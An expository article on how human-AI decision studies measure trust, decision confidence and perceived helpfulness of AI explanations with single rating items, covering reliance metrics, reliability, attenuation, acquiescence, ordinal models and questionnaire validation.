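# Measuring trust, confidence and perceived helpfulness of AI explanations with single rating items

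## The three ratings and the behaviour they are compared with

An AI explanation is anything an AI system shows alongside its output to give the user a reason for it, such as highlighted words in a film review, a few similar cases or a paragraph of text. Researchers test these explanations in experiments with human participants, usually with a questionnaire that asks participants to rate how far they trust the AI, how confident they are in their own decision and how helpful they found the explanation. Each rating often uses one statement with a scale, commonly of seven points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A statement rated in this way is called an agreement item, or Likert item. It is a single item if it is the only measure of, for example, trust or confidence. Such ratings are easy to collect and average, but it is less clear what they measure or how they relate to what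 the same people do with the AI's advice.

### A typical study

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed over 100 papers and found a common study design in which the AI supplies a prediction or recommendation and the person may follow or ignore it. The tasks include judging whether a defendant will reoffend, approving loans, and guessing what food a fictional alien would like.

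In a recent fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers (people recruited and paid through an online platform) judge eight claims each. For each claim, the screen showed the AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and a short text. The text justified the verdict for some participants, explained the AI's uncertainty for others, and only restated the verdict and percentage for a control group. Participants could also click on boxes to open two evidence documents. They then had five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Warren and colleagues measured decision confidence and the usefulness of the explanation with one seven-point item each, and trust with a scale of several five-point items.

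The new buttons were chosen after early pilot sessions in which participants had to say whether the claim was true or false, and often read the evidence but neglected the AI. The new buttons drew attention to the AI. However, a participant who asks for more research has declined the AI's advice without giving their own answer, and nobody knows what they would have decided without the advice.

Many researchers therefore collect a first answer before showing the AI's prediction. In the 2026 study *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants decided alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing its explanation, rating their confidence each time. This separates the effect of the prediction from the effect of the explanation, which would be combined if participants made only one decision at the end.

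The timing of the trust question also varies. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every decision, once they had learned whether they and the AI had been right, so they could base each rating on the AI's track record. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked about trust only at the end. By then some participants had worked through thirty test mazes with an AI's suggestions but no feedback on their answers, so they had to rely on their impressions of the AI.

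### What each rating is about

Reported trust is an attitude towards the AI system. Decision confidence is how sure a participant is that their own answer is correct. Perceived helpfulness is how much the participant thinks the explanation helped or, in many studies, how much the AI's assistance as a whole helped. A participant can give a low rating on one of these and high ratings on the others. For example, she may distrust an AI, find its explanation very helpful because it exposes a mistake, and feel sure that she was right to reject the advice. Items that each cover only one of the three might read "I trust the AI", "I am confident that my decision is correct" and "The explanation helped me decide".

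Published items often separate trust, confidence and behaviour less clearly. The trust scale of Vasconcelos and colleagues has six seven-point items. One is "I trust the AI". Another, "I have confidence in the advice given by the AI", applies "confidence" to the advice rather than to the participant's own decision. If she has just adopted that advice, the two are the same answer, and it is hard to see how she could have confidence in only one. Three other items use the verbs "depend" and "rely", so the attitude score already includes something close to a report of behaviour.

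In *Selective Explanations* (2023), Lai, Zhang and colleagues used single five-point items in a study where participants judged, with an AI's help, whether film reviews were positive or negative. The item labelled "Confidence" measures whether participants would feel comfortable using the AI to find reviews when choosing a film, which is closer to an intention than to confidence in their judgements. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses a very similar item to measure trust, with participants rating from 1 to 5 how much they would trust each AI "for decision-making in the future". The helpfulness item in the film study reads "I find the information provided by the AI helpful for making movie sentiment judgments". "Information" covers both the predicted label and the highlighted words that explain it, so a participant who copied the label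 and never looked at the highlights could strongly agree.

Studies also differ in what they ask participants to trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), the five-point trust item concerned "the information presented in this paragraph" and did not mention a system. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) adapted a scale for trust in automation by replacing the system with the explanation. This produced "I can trust this explanation" and "I mistrust the decisions of the explanation", although an explanation makes no decisions. *Adjust for Trust* treats its 0–10 trust rating as a record of the user's belief in the AI's helpfulness, which merges trust with perceived helpfulness by definition. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) did better by adding one question, so that participants rated their trust in the AI's answers and in the supporting information separately.

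A scale's label can change after the data are collected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same figures as Warren and colleagues but presents the trust scale as a measure of "subjective reliance". Anyone who compares studies by their labels would count the same result twice, once as a finding about trust and once as a finding about subjective reliance. Statistical analysis is needed to tell whether participants keep the three objects apart when they answer, because the wordings alone cannot show this.

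### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Much of this research still uses the definition of trust that Lee and See (2004) gave in *Trust in Automation*. For them, trust is a person's attitude that someone or something else will help them get what they want when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or acting on its advice. Lee and See hold that trust influences reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its user to understand completely. In their terms, people misuse automation when they rely on it inappropriately and disuse it when they reject what it can do well. They note that reliance is often a matter of degree, although they write as if people either use automation or do not.

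The condition about vulnerability is easy to forget in an online experiment. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) call trust effectively meaningless where nothing bad can happen. In most of the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants received four dollars whichever exit they chose. An answer to "I trust the AI" after such a session may be a sincere estimate of the AI's competence, but it probably captures little of the attitude Lee and See had in mind, because the participant had so little to lose.

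Researchers also differ in what they mean by "trust". Warren and colleagues note that researchers typically treat it as a willingness or intent to rely, which is somewhere between an attitude and an act. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) counted how often participants switched to the AI's prediction and called the result trust. They argued that self-reported trust may be a poor guide to trusting behaviour, and that behaviour is what ultimately matters when people decide with an AI's help. This is a good reason to record behaviour but a weaker reason to call it "trust", since doing so leaves no way to ask whether people who trust an AI more also rely on it more.

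Behaviour also has causes other than trust. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy operators may go along with automation because they have no time to check it, and that people rely on themselves when the risk is high. They therefore treat reliance as separate from trust, though trust may produce it. The same caution applies to chat logs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that a conversation record shows what the user typed next but little of what the user privately believed or later decided.

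### How common the ratings are

Kohn and colleagues searched the literature on trust in automation from 1970 to June 2020 and found thirty measures: sixteen kinds of self-report, nine kinds of behaviour and a handful of physiological signals. The most common measure was the custom scale, which researchers had written themselves or used without citing a source. Most custom scales had only one item, typically "To what degree do you trust" followed by the name of the system. Kohn and colleagues object mainly to researchers improvising items, because the results are hard to apply to other studies. They accept short measures in some circumstances, and recommend that researchers who need one take an item from a longer validated scale and cite it.

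Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed a narrower and more recent set of experiments. From 729 search results they kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, meaning whether people follow an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Twenty of these also collected subjective measures. Eight recorded confidence ratings, four recorded usefulness or helpfulness, and nine measured trust in some form. Five of those nine used an established trust-in-automation questionnaire. By their listing, only one of the 22 studies measured trust, confidence and usefulness together.

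Raees and Papangelis included only studies with behavioural measures, so the 20 out of 22 cannot show how many researchers collect only ratings. It does show that researchers who record behaviour usually collect ratings too. Not all the trust ratings in the review are single items, as Vasconcelos and colleagues used a six-item scale.

### Measuring what people do

Most behavioural measures need the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer for each decision. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies collected a first answer.

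Suppose a participant makes 20 decisions with two possible answers each, and the AI is right on 15 of them. Her first answer is right on 10 of those 15. She disagrees with the AI on the other five and switches to its answer on three of them. On the five decisions where the AI is wrong, her first answer is right three times, and she switches to the AI's wrong answer on one of those three. If she keeps her first answer whenever the AI agrees with it, her decisions divide as follows.

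| | First answer matched the AI | Switched to the AI | Kept her own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| AI wrong | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI ÷ all decisions | 16/20 = 80% |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 4/8 = 50% |
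| Overreliance | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 3/5 = 60% |
| Underreliance | correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice | 2/15 = 13% |
| Accuracy before advice | correct first answers ÷ all decisions | 13/20 = 65% |
| Accuracy after advice | correct final answers ÷ all decisions | 15/20 = 75% |

Her 80% agreement rate overstates her reliance on the AI, because in 12 of the 16 cases where she agreed, she had reached the same answer before seeing any advice. This much overlap is not unusual. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, 63% of first answers in one group and 59% in the other matched the AI's label. Agreement also depends on how often the AI is right during the session. Lai and colleagues' model was right on 85% of its test reviews, but they chose the 20 reviews for their participants so that half the predictions were wrong. A perfect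 judge would have agreed with that AI 50% of the time, and with the AI in the example 75% of the time.

Agreement does not determine accuracy either. With this AI, a person who accepted all 15 correct answers and one wrong one would also agree on 16 of 20 decisions, and would be right on 19. Someone who accepted all five wrong answers and only 11 correct ones would have the same agreement rate of 80% but be right on 11. At 80% agreement, accuracy can therefore range from 55% to 95%.

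Overreliance is closer to what researchers worry about, but it also has problems. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that random guessing between two answers produces 50% overreliance, so they gave their mazes four possible exits, which lowers the figure to 25%. The 60% here comes from a two-answer task, so it is not far above chance, and it is based on only five cases. In two of those cases, the participant made the same mistake as the AI without its help, so the advice did not mislead her and at most failed to alert her to the mistake.

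Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that leave such cases out and count only initial disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects by switching to correct advice, here 3/5 or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that she keeps against wrong advice, here 2/3 or 67%. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis defines overreliance differently, as the number of correct first answers that the person changes to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. Underreliance has the same denominator. The participant's overreliance is then 1/8, or 12.5%, and her underreliance is 2/8, or 25%. The same behaviour therefore counts, on balance, as relying too much on the AI under the table's definitions and too little under the appendix's, so a correlation between trust and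 "overreliance" means little unless one knows the denominator.

The AI's advice led her to correct three wrong answers and change one right answer to a wrong one, a net gain in accuracy of two decisions in 20. Her final accuracy of 75% equals the AI's, so she would have done as well by accepting every answer it gave.

The last behaviour that researchers often compare with ratings is time, which they measure in different ways. Lai and colleagues measured the total time from the first film review to the last. *To Believe or Not To Believe* analysed the time taken for each judgement, and only for correct responses. The interpretation of time is also contested, and whether a fast or slow response indicates trust depends on the task. According to Kohn and colleagues, researchers take a quick decision about the AI's advice as a sign of trust, because a doubtful person would stop to consider. In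 monitoring tasks, however, they take a slow reaction to an alarm as a sign of trust, because the operator had stopped watching.

### What a trust rating of 6 would add

If the participant in the example rates the item "I trust the AI" 6 out of 7, her rating fits her 80% agreement with the AI well enough. It fits her 50% switch rate less well, because she kept her own answer in half of the cases where she and the AI differed.

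The 6 might instead be her estimate of how good the AI is. A favourable opinion would be justified, since the AI is right 75% of the time and she is right 65% of the time, but without feedback she knows neither number. She saw only that the AI agreed with her first answer 12 times and contradicted it eight times. Her 6 could mean little more than that the AI's answers usually matched her own.

Her rating cannot measure her overreliance. She accepted three wrong answers because she did not recognise them as wrong, so she could hardly take those errors into account. A participant who accepted one wrong answer and another who accepted all five might both honestly mark 6.

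We cannot tell whether a rating of 6 is too high, because no point on an agreement scale corresponds to 75% accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the AI's accuracy on a slider from 0 to 100%, and that estimate can be compared with the AI's actual accuracy. If the participant had set the slider to 85%, she would have overrated the AI by ten percentage points.

Even if her trust rating of 6 were perfectly meaningful, it would not show whether she will rely on the AI. Kohn and colleagues describe an older measure by Lee and Moray that pairs the question about trust with one about confidence in doing the task oneself. According to Lee and Moray, people hand a task to automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. Someone who rates her trust at 6 would therefore keep her own answers if she were almost certain of her ability, but switch to the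 AI's if she felt lost.

If she rated her confidence after each decision, we could check whether the ratings were higher for her 15 correct final answers than for her five wrong ones. A single confidence rating at the end of the session would not allow this. Her helpfulness rating of 6 is naturally compared with the two extra correct decisions, but those resulted from the AI's answer and its explanation together. If both appeared on the screen at the same time, we cannot tell from her record whether she is right that the explanation was what helped.

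## What one seven-point agreement item can measure

Suppose the participant who rated "I trust the AI" 6 out of 7 saw the same statement an hour later and marked 5, although nothing had happened to change her mind. She may have hesitated between two points, or read the statement a little differently. Psychologists have long dealt with such chance variation in tests and attitude questionnaires, and their theory of measurement shows how much it matters when researchers compare a rating with behaviour.

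### True score and random error

Classical test theory, the standard account, treats each answer as a sum:

observed score = true score + random error

The true score is the average answer a person would give over many repetitions of the question if her attitude stayed the same and she forgot her earlier answers. The error is the gap between that average and today's answer. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and have no connection with the true score or with the errors in other measures. The variance of the observed scores (a measure of how widely they spread) is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the true share of the total:

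reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

If the trust ratings in a study have a variance of 2.0, of which 1.2 comes from lasting differences between people and 0.8 from error, the reliability is .60. The typical error is √0.8, or about 0.9 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and people round to the nearest point, someone with a true score of 5 marks 5 only about 42% of the time, so a one-point difference between two participants is weak evidence that their true scores differ.

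High reliability does not guarantee that the item measures trust. If a participant always takes "the AI" to mean AI in general, her misreading is part of her true score, not measurement error, because it is the same each time. Whether the true score reflects the intended attitude is a matter of validity.

Longer questionnaires reduce the effect of a respondent's mistakes. Spector, an organisational psychologist who wrote a guide to multi-item scales, gives the example of a seven-point item, "I dislike my job", and a respondent who overlooks the "dis". He marks 1 instead of 7, which reverses his score. If he makes the same mistake on one of five items and marks 7 on the others, his total falls only from 35 to 29.

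Random error affects group averages less, because upward and downward errors nearly cancel in a large group. It does not bias the difference between two explanations' mean ratings, but it makes that difference harder to detect. Suppose one explanation raises true trust by half a standard deviation. With a reliability of .60, the ratings differ by only 0.39 standard deviations (0.50 × √.60). A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference then needs about 106 people per group instead of 64.

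### How error weakens a correlation

Correlations are different, because error makes them too small on average however many people take part. Take a trust rating X and a measure of behaviour Y, such as the switch rate. The errors have no connection with anything else, so they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which is the extent to which the two rise and fall together. They do widen the spread of both measures. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so error enlarges only the denominator. Since the standard deviation of the true scores is √reliability times that of the observed scores, it follows that

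observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

This weakening is called attenuation. Suppose trust and reliance truly correlate at .50, the trust item has a reliability of .60, and the behavioural measure of reliance has a reliability of .70. The expected observed correlation is .50 × √(.60 × .70), or about .32.

Observed behaviour measures a participant's general tendency with error, because researchers see only a few of her decisions. The participant in the earlier example disagreed with the AI eight times. Someone who switches half the time in the long run would switch two to six times in 93% of such sessions, so the observed switch rate could easily be 25% or 75%.

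Adding up several items reduces the error in the rating. With five equally good items, the true part of the total has 25 times the variance of one item's true part, while the error variance grows only fivefold because the errors partly cancel. For k items, the same reasoning gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of k items = (k × reliability of one item) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one item)

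Five items with a reliability of .60 each therefore have a joint reliability of 3.0 ÷ 3.4, or .88. The higher reliability raises the expected correlation with behaviour and lowers the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

| | One item | Five items |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the trust rating | .60 | .88 |
| Reliability of the behaviour | .70 | .70 |
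| True correlation | .50 | .50 |
| Expected observed correlation | .32 | .39 |
| Participants needed for 80% power | about 73 | about 49 |

Even a perfect questionnaire would raise the correlation only to .42, because the behaviour would still be measured with error. Doubling the number of decisions while keeping the single item would raise it to .35. In this example, adding four questions at the end raises the correlation more than doubling the number of decisions does, and takes far less time.

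Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one, but only if they know the reliabilities. For the same behaviour and an observed correlation of .32, the estimate is .61 if the item's reliability is .40, .50 if it is .60, and .43 if it is .80.

### Estimating the reliability of one item

Researchers usually estimate reliability by measuring internal consistency, most often with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the correlations between the items of a scale. Calculating alpha requires at least two items, as the user-research firm MeasuringU points out, so researchers have to estimate a single item's reliability another way.

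One option is to measure test-retest reliability by asking the same people twice and correlating their answers. Matthews, Pineault and Hong (2022), in *Normalizing the Use of Single-Item Measures*, did this with single items for 91 constructs from organisational psychology, such as workload, career satisfaction and trust in a supervisor. Separate groups of 122 to 147 employed adults answered twice, either a day, two weeks or a month apart. The retest coefficient was at least .60 for 48 of the 91 items after a day, 63 after two weeks and 30 after a month. The questions also covered different periods, which may explain the surprising rise from one day to two weeks, since working days may differ from one another more than fortnights do.

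Retests count every real change of mind as error, which is their main weakness. Matthews and colleagues found a coefficient of only .41 after a month for their item on whether a supervisor is respectful and polite, and suggest that supervisors may have behaved differently in that time. Trust in an AI changes even faster, because participants learn about the system as they use it. A researcher could repeat the question immediately, before participants learn more, but they would then remember their first answer. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) cites evidence that people need at least 20 minutes to forget it, which is longer than many online experiments last.

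The other option is to give people both the single item and a longer scale for the same construct, and to solve the attenuation formula for the item's reliability:

reliability of the item = (observed r)² ÷ ((true r)² × reliability of the scale)

The true correlation between item and scale is unknown, so researchers often set it to 1, which gives the lowest estimate of the item's reliability. *Estimating the Reliability of a Single-Item Measure* introduced this approach with items on job satisfaction and on participation in decisions, and the minimum reliability averaged .57. In 1997 Wanous and colleagues applied the approach in a meta-analysis of 17 studies of job satisfaction. The single items correlated .63 on average with the longer scales, or .67 after correction for error in the scales. If item and scale measure exactly the same thing, the item's reliability is .67², or .45. If their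 true correlation is .90, the estimate rises to .55. Wanous and colleagues' own estimates ranged from .45 to .69, depending on the assumptions.

The item appears more reliable when the assumed match between item and scale is worse. A low correlation between the two may therefore mean that the item is unreliable, or that it reliably measures something else.

Correlations between similar items give a rough estimate of how reliable a single item on trust in AI is. If the statements in a scale were interchangeable, their average correlation would equal the reliability of one of them. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested a 12-statement scale, with each statement rated on seven points from "not at all" to "extremely", and found average correlations between .48 and .65. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*,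 a study with an industrial robot, two five-point agreement items, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", correlated between .71 and .89. The higher figures probably overestimate the reliability of a single item, because the two statements are nearly synonymous and a passing mood would affect both answers alike. A reliability of .60 is a reasonable assumption for a single trust item, but it is not a known value.

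### What the word "agree" adds

Besides random error, an answer reflects the method, meaning the format of the question and how the person handles it. Saris and colleagues divide the systematic part of an answer into this method effect and the opinion that the question is about. They use "validity" narrowly to mean the opinion's share of the systematic part. Multiplying reliability by validity gives what they call quality, the share of all variation in the answers that reflects the opinion.

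The best-known method effect of agreement items is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. According to Saris and colleagues, more than a hundred studies have found it in some respondents, and three explanations have some support. Some people agree out of politeness. Others assume that the researcher believes the statement and defer to the researcher as an expert. Still others take a shortcut, because reasons for a statement are easier to think of than reasons against it. All three could apply to a crowdworker who reads "The explanation helped me decide" at the end of a paid task.

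Agreement items also add a step, because a participant answering "I trust the AI" must first decide how much she trusts it and then convert that into a level of agreement. Disagreement is especially ambiguous. Someone who disagrees that the explanation helped may have found it misleading, or may have made up her mind before reading it. "Strongly" is ambiguous too, since some people use it for an extreme opinion and others for a moderate opinion that they are sure of. If each person sticks to one reading, these differences become stable personal styles, and one participant's 5 may express as much trust as another's 7.

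Item-specific questions avoid the translation by offering answers on the dimension itself. Participants would answer "How helpful was the explanation?" on a scale from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews national samples. In one experiment, in 23 countries, some respondents rated their agreement on seven points that their country should allow more immigrants of various kinds. Others chose one of four answers from "allow many" to "allow none". The quality of the agreement items was .44 to .47, and that of the item-specific questions asked at the same stage was .76 to .77. In another experiment, on the consequences of immigration, quality was .27 to .35 for seven-point agreement items and .76 to .81 for item-specific questions with eleven points.

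Method effects, rather than random error, caused most of this loss. They made up between 39% and 58% of the systematic variation in the seven-point agreement items, whose reliability ranged from .56 to .96. A retest would not have revealed these effects, because a person who agrees with every item today will probably do so again next month.

Five-point agreement items did better than seven-point ones in both experiments, but MeasuringU recommends seven, nine or eleven points for a single item. The comparison by Saris and colleagues does not settle which is better, because their five-point scale had a label on every point and their seven-point scale had labels only at the ends.

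MeasuringU, however, found little sign of acquiescence, and found that mixing positive and negative statements, a common remedy, did more harm than good. The survey results also count against this remedy. Statements that doctors "usually" treat patients in a certain way had a quality of about .40, but versions with "rarely" had a quality of about .20. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has instead rewritten its answer options. None of this evidence concerns AI explanations, and people may find a question about an AI they have just used easier to answer than one about immigration policy.

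However, if the method effects are anywhere near as large, they distort comparisons between the three ratings. Suppose that trust and perceived helpfulness are unrelated, and that each agreement item has a reliability of .73 and a validity of .50, roughly as in the second immigration experiment. If participants bring the same answering style to both items, the ratings will still correlate at .73 × .50, or .37, because of shared-method variance. Behaviour does not share that style, so the method effect acts like additional error when a rating is correlated with behaviour. A true correlation of .50 between trust and behaviour, with a reliability of .70 for the behaviour, would appear as .25 instead of the .32 calculated earlier. Single agreement items can therefore inflate the correlations between ratings and weaken their correlations with behaviour.

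Random assignment removes part of the problem. If people who tend to agree with statements are equally common in two groups, they raise both means by about the same amount, so the difference between the means barely changes. Comparing each person's ratings with their own earlier ratings also cancels out a stable response style.

### Equal means, different answers

Researchers usually summarise ratings by their mean, as if the step from 4 to 5 were as large as the step from 6 to 7. Answers to an agreement item are ordinal, which means that they have a known order but the steps between them may not be equal. In this invented example, 100 people rate each of two explanations for helpfulness.

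| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Explanation B | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 4.6 |

Comparing the mean ratings of explanations A and B shows no difference. But most people found A moderately helpful, while 25 people gave B one of the two lowest ratings and 45 gave it one of the two highest. A designer would want to know which people gave B the low ratings.

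A participant who already marks 7 cannot give a better explanation a higher rating. When many participants rate near the top of the scale, this ceiling effect hides improvements, and it weakens correlations because the ratings vary little.

An ordered-probit model deals with both problems by treating the seven answers as slices of a continuous opinion. It assumes that the opinion follows a bell curve in each group, with its own mean and spread, and that six thresholds divide the curve. People whose opinion lies below the lowest threshold mark 1, those between the two lowest mark 2, and so on up to 7. The probability of answer k is

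Φ((upper threshold − mean) ÷ spread) − Φ((lower threshold − mean) ÷ spread)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced. Applied to the table, it would show that opinions about explanation B have a much wider spread.

The two methods can rank explanations in opposite order. Suppose the thresholds lie at 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 6.5. Opinions about explanation C have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and opinions about explanation D have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 3. D has the higher average opinion, and half of its users mark 7, compared with 31% for C. But users with very high opinions of D can mark no higher than 7, while those with low opinions can mark ratings far below that. The mean rating is therefore 5.6 for D and 5.9 for C.

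Liddell and Kruschke (2018) demonstrated such reversals in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, and showed that treating ratings as plain numbers can produce false differences or miss real ones. All 68 psychology articles in their survey had treated ratings this way. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on ordinal models using free software, so convenience is no longer a strong reason to treat ratings as plain numbers. But when two groups have a similar spread and few answers at the ends of the scale, both methods will usually lead to the same conclusion.

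An ordered-probit comparison is valid only if the thresholds between scale points are the same in each group. They will differ if one explanation changes how people use the scale, for example by making them reluctant to mark 7. The model also cannot make an unreliable item reliable or show that agreement with the item measures trust.

### When participants answer

The same item measures different things depending on when participants answer it. After a single decision, "I trust the AI" is likely to reflect the advice the participant has just seen. After a block of decisions, the rating summarizes her experience over that block, and at the end of the session it depends on what she remembers and how she weighs it. Of 128 highly cited articles covered by *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), 88 measured trust only once.

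Participants in the robot study rated their trust before working with the robot, after a block without errors, after a block in which one of its cues was wrong, and after another block without errors. The researchers could therefore look separately at how trust formed, whether the error damaged it and whether it recovered. A single rating at the end would have combined all this in one number, and two participants whose trust had changed in very different ways could have given the same rating.

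A late rating also makes cause and effect harder to separate. If trust measured at the end of a session correlates with reliance during it, trust may have led people to follow the AI, or people who often followed it may have concluded afterward that they trusted it. A rating taken before the next decision at least precedes the reliance it is used to explain.

Frequent questions interrupt the task and remind participants to think about trust. McGrath and colleagues note that a 12-item scale may influence how people interact with an AI, which is why researchers tend to save it for the end. A single item is much less intrusive. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes an even lighter method, in which participants report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last answer. This method records when trust changes, but not its level.

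Repeating a single item can also make up for its low reliability. If a participant answers after each of five decisions, her trust stays the same and her errors are independent, then the average of her answers has a reliability of .88, the same as the Spearman-Brown formula gives for five items. In practice, she may remember her last answer and repeat it along with its error. Repetition also cannot correct a badly worded statement, because she misreads it the same way every time.

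Song, Howe and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Concurrent and Predictive Validity of Single Items*, tested single items in studies that question people repeatedly in daily life. The single items correlated only .24 to .61 with the longer measures, but were significant predictors in 27 of 29 models. The longer measures generally did better, though in most cases only modestly. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of how drivers react when automation fails, also used a single trust item. The researchers acknowledged that such an item is imprecise and doesn't show why a driver chose a particular score, but considered it effective for a study like theirs.

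### When one item is enough

The strongest evidence in favour of single items comes from Matthews and colleagues. After checking content, clarity, retest reliability and relations with other measures, they rated 75 of their 91 items as having very good or extensive validity. They also compared how strongly a single item and a longer scale for the same construct correlated with a third measure. The longer scale did significantly better in 12% of the 273 comparisons and the single item in 7%, and using one item lowered the correlation by an average of only .02. Spector, who had been sceptical, wrote that the results convinced him.

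The loss is smaller than the attenuation formula suggests. If a scale with a reliability of .88 correlates at .45 with another measure, an item with a reliability of .60 should correlate with it at about .37, a loss of .08. One possible reason is that the third measures were also questionnaires filled in by the same people. People who are generally content at work may answer favourably throughout, and a broad single item can pick up that contentment. The results therefore do not show how well single items predict behaviour, which researchers need to know in most studies of AI explanations.

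The single item for trust in a supervisor correlated .52 with the longer scale for trust in a supervisor, but .80 with a scale for the supervisor's effectiveness as a leader. The longer trust scale correlated only .53 with leader effectiveness, so the single item was a much better predictor of it. But the item may mostly measure whether people think they have a good boss, since it was more closely related to effectiveness than to trust. An item for trust in coworkers correlated .76 with its longer scale, so single items about trust do not always have this problem.

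Matthews and colleagues also took more care than most researchers who improvise an item. They started from published definitions, often worked the definition or examples into the item, and had 20 doctoral students review the wording. A few items still failed. The one for extrinsic motivation (the wish to work for external rewards) correlated at −.05 with its longer scale.

Methodologists usually advise using single items only for narrow constructs, because a broad construct has several parts and each respondent may think of a different one. *A caveat on using single-item versus multiple-item scales* reached this conclusion from data on the belief that the world is just, and found only qualified support for single items even when the construct is homogeneous. Matthews and colleagues tested this advice by asking 103 experts to rate the breadth of each of the 91 constructs. Breadth was not significantly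 related to the items' reliability or validity. This surprised them, and they noted that they had excluded constructs with inconsistent definitions, which may have removed the broadest ones.

Such a filter might remove trust in AI, because researchers disagree so much about its definition. Trust can refer to an AI's competence or to its honesty, and to one answer or to the whole system. A researcher who has room for only one item can at least choose a tested one. In the study by McGrath and colleagues, "I can trust the system" correlated between .84 and .91 with the full scale. The item is therefore a good summary of the scale, but if the rating drops after an error, the researcher can't tell whether the participant now doubts the AI's competence or its honesty.

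Decision confidence is narrower than trust. "How sure are you that this answer is correct?" concerns one property of one answer, and participants can easily respond after every decision, so a single item is a natural choice. Perceived helpfulness lies between the two. An explanation can help a person decide faster, understand the case or notice a mistake by the AI, but it may not do all three. An item that names one of these, such as "How much did the explanation help you judge whether the AI was right?", covers less than "The explanation was helpful", but its answers are easier to interpret.

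## Questionnaire validation studies: whether the ratings measure separate things

A participant who rates trust, confidence and helpfulness all at 6 may hold three separate opinions, or she may be recording one good impression of the session three times. Researchers cannot tell which from her answers alone, but correlations across many participants can help. Psychologists use these correlations to validate a questionnaire, which means checking that its items measure what they are supposed to measure. Most validation work on AI concerns trust, so researchers know more about what trust ratings measure than about how they differ from ratings of confidence and helpfulness.

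### How validation works

Factor analysis uses the correlations between items to look for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced them. An item's loading is its correlation with its factor. If two items depend on a single factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of .80 and .70 should correlate at .56. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher uses the data to estimate how many factors there are. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes the number beforehand and measures how much the predicted correlations differ from the observed ones.

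Factor analysis needs several items per factor, so it can't show whether three single items measure three things or one. Suppose a study has one item each for trust, confidence and helpfulness. Trust correlates at .50 with helpfulness and at .40 with confidence, and helpfulness and confidence correlate at .30. A single factor with loadings of .82 for trust, .61 for helpfulness and .49 for confidence reproduces all three correlations exactly, but three distinct but related attitudes would fit them equally well. Three correlations are just enough to calculate three loadings, so no data are left to test the single-factor model.

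Researchers also compare a questionnaire with other measures. It has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with measures of the same or a closely related attitude, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with measures of something else. It has predictive validity if it predicts the outcomes it should, such as whether people will use a system. A trust scale that correlated at .90 with general cheerfulness would lack discriminant validity, even if it predicted use well.

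### Trust and distrust

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is now the most used questionnaire on trust in AI. They designed it for automation in general, after analysing which words people connect with trust in machines. Seven of its 12 statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Participants rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), so these are not strictly agreement items. Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust correlated at about −.95 and concluded that they were opposite ends of one dimension. If so, researchers can reverse the five unfavourable ratings and average all 12.

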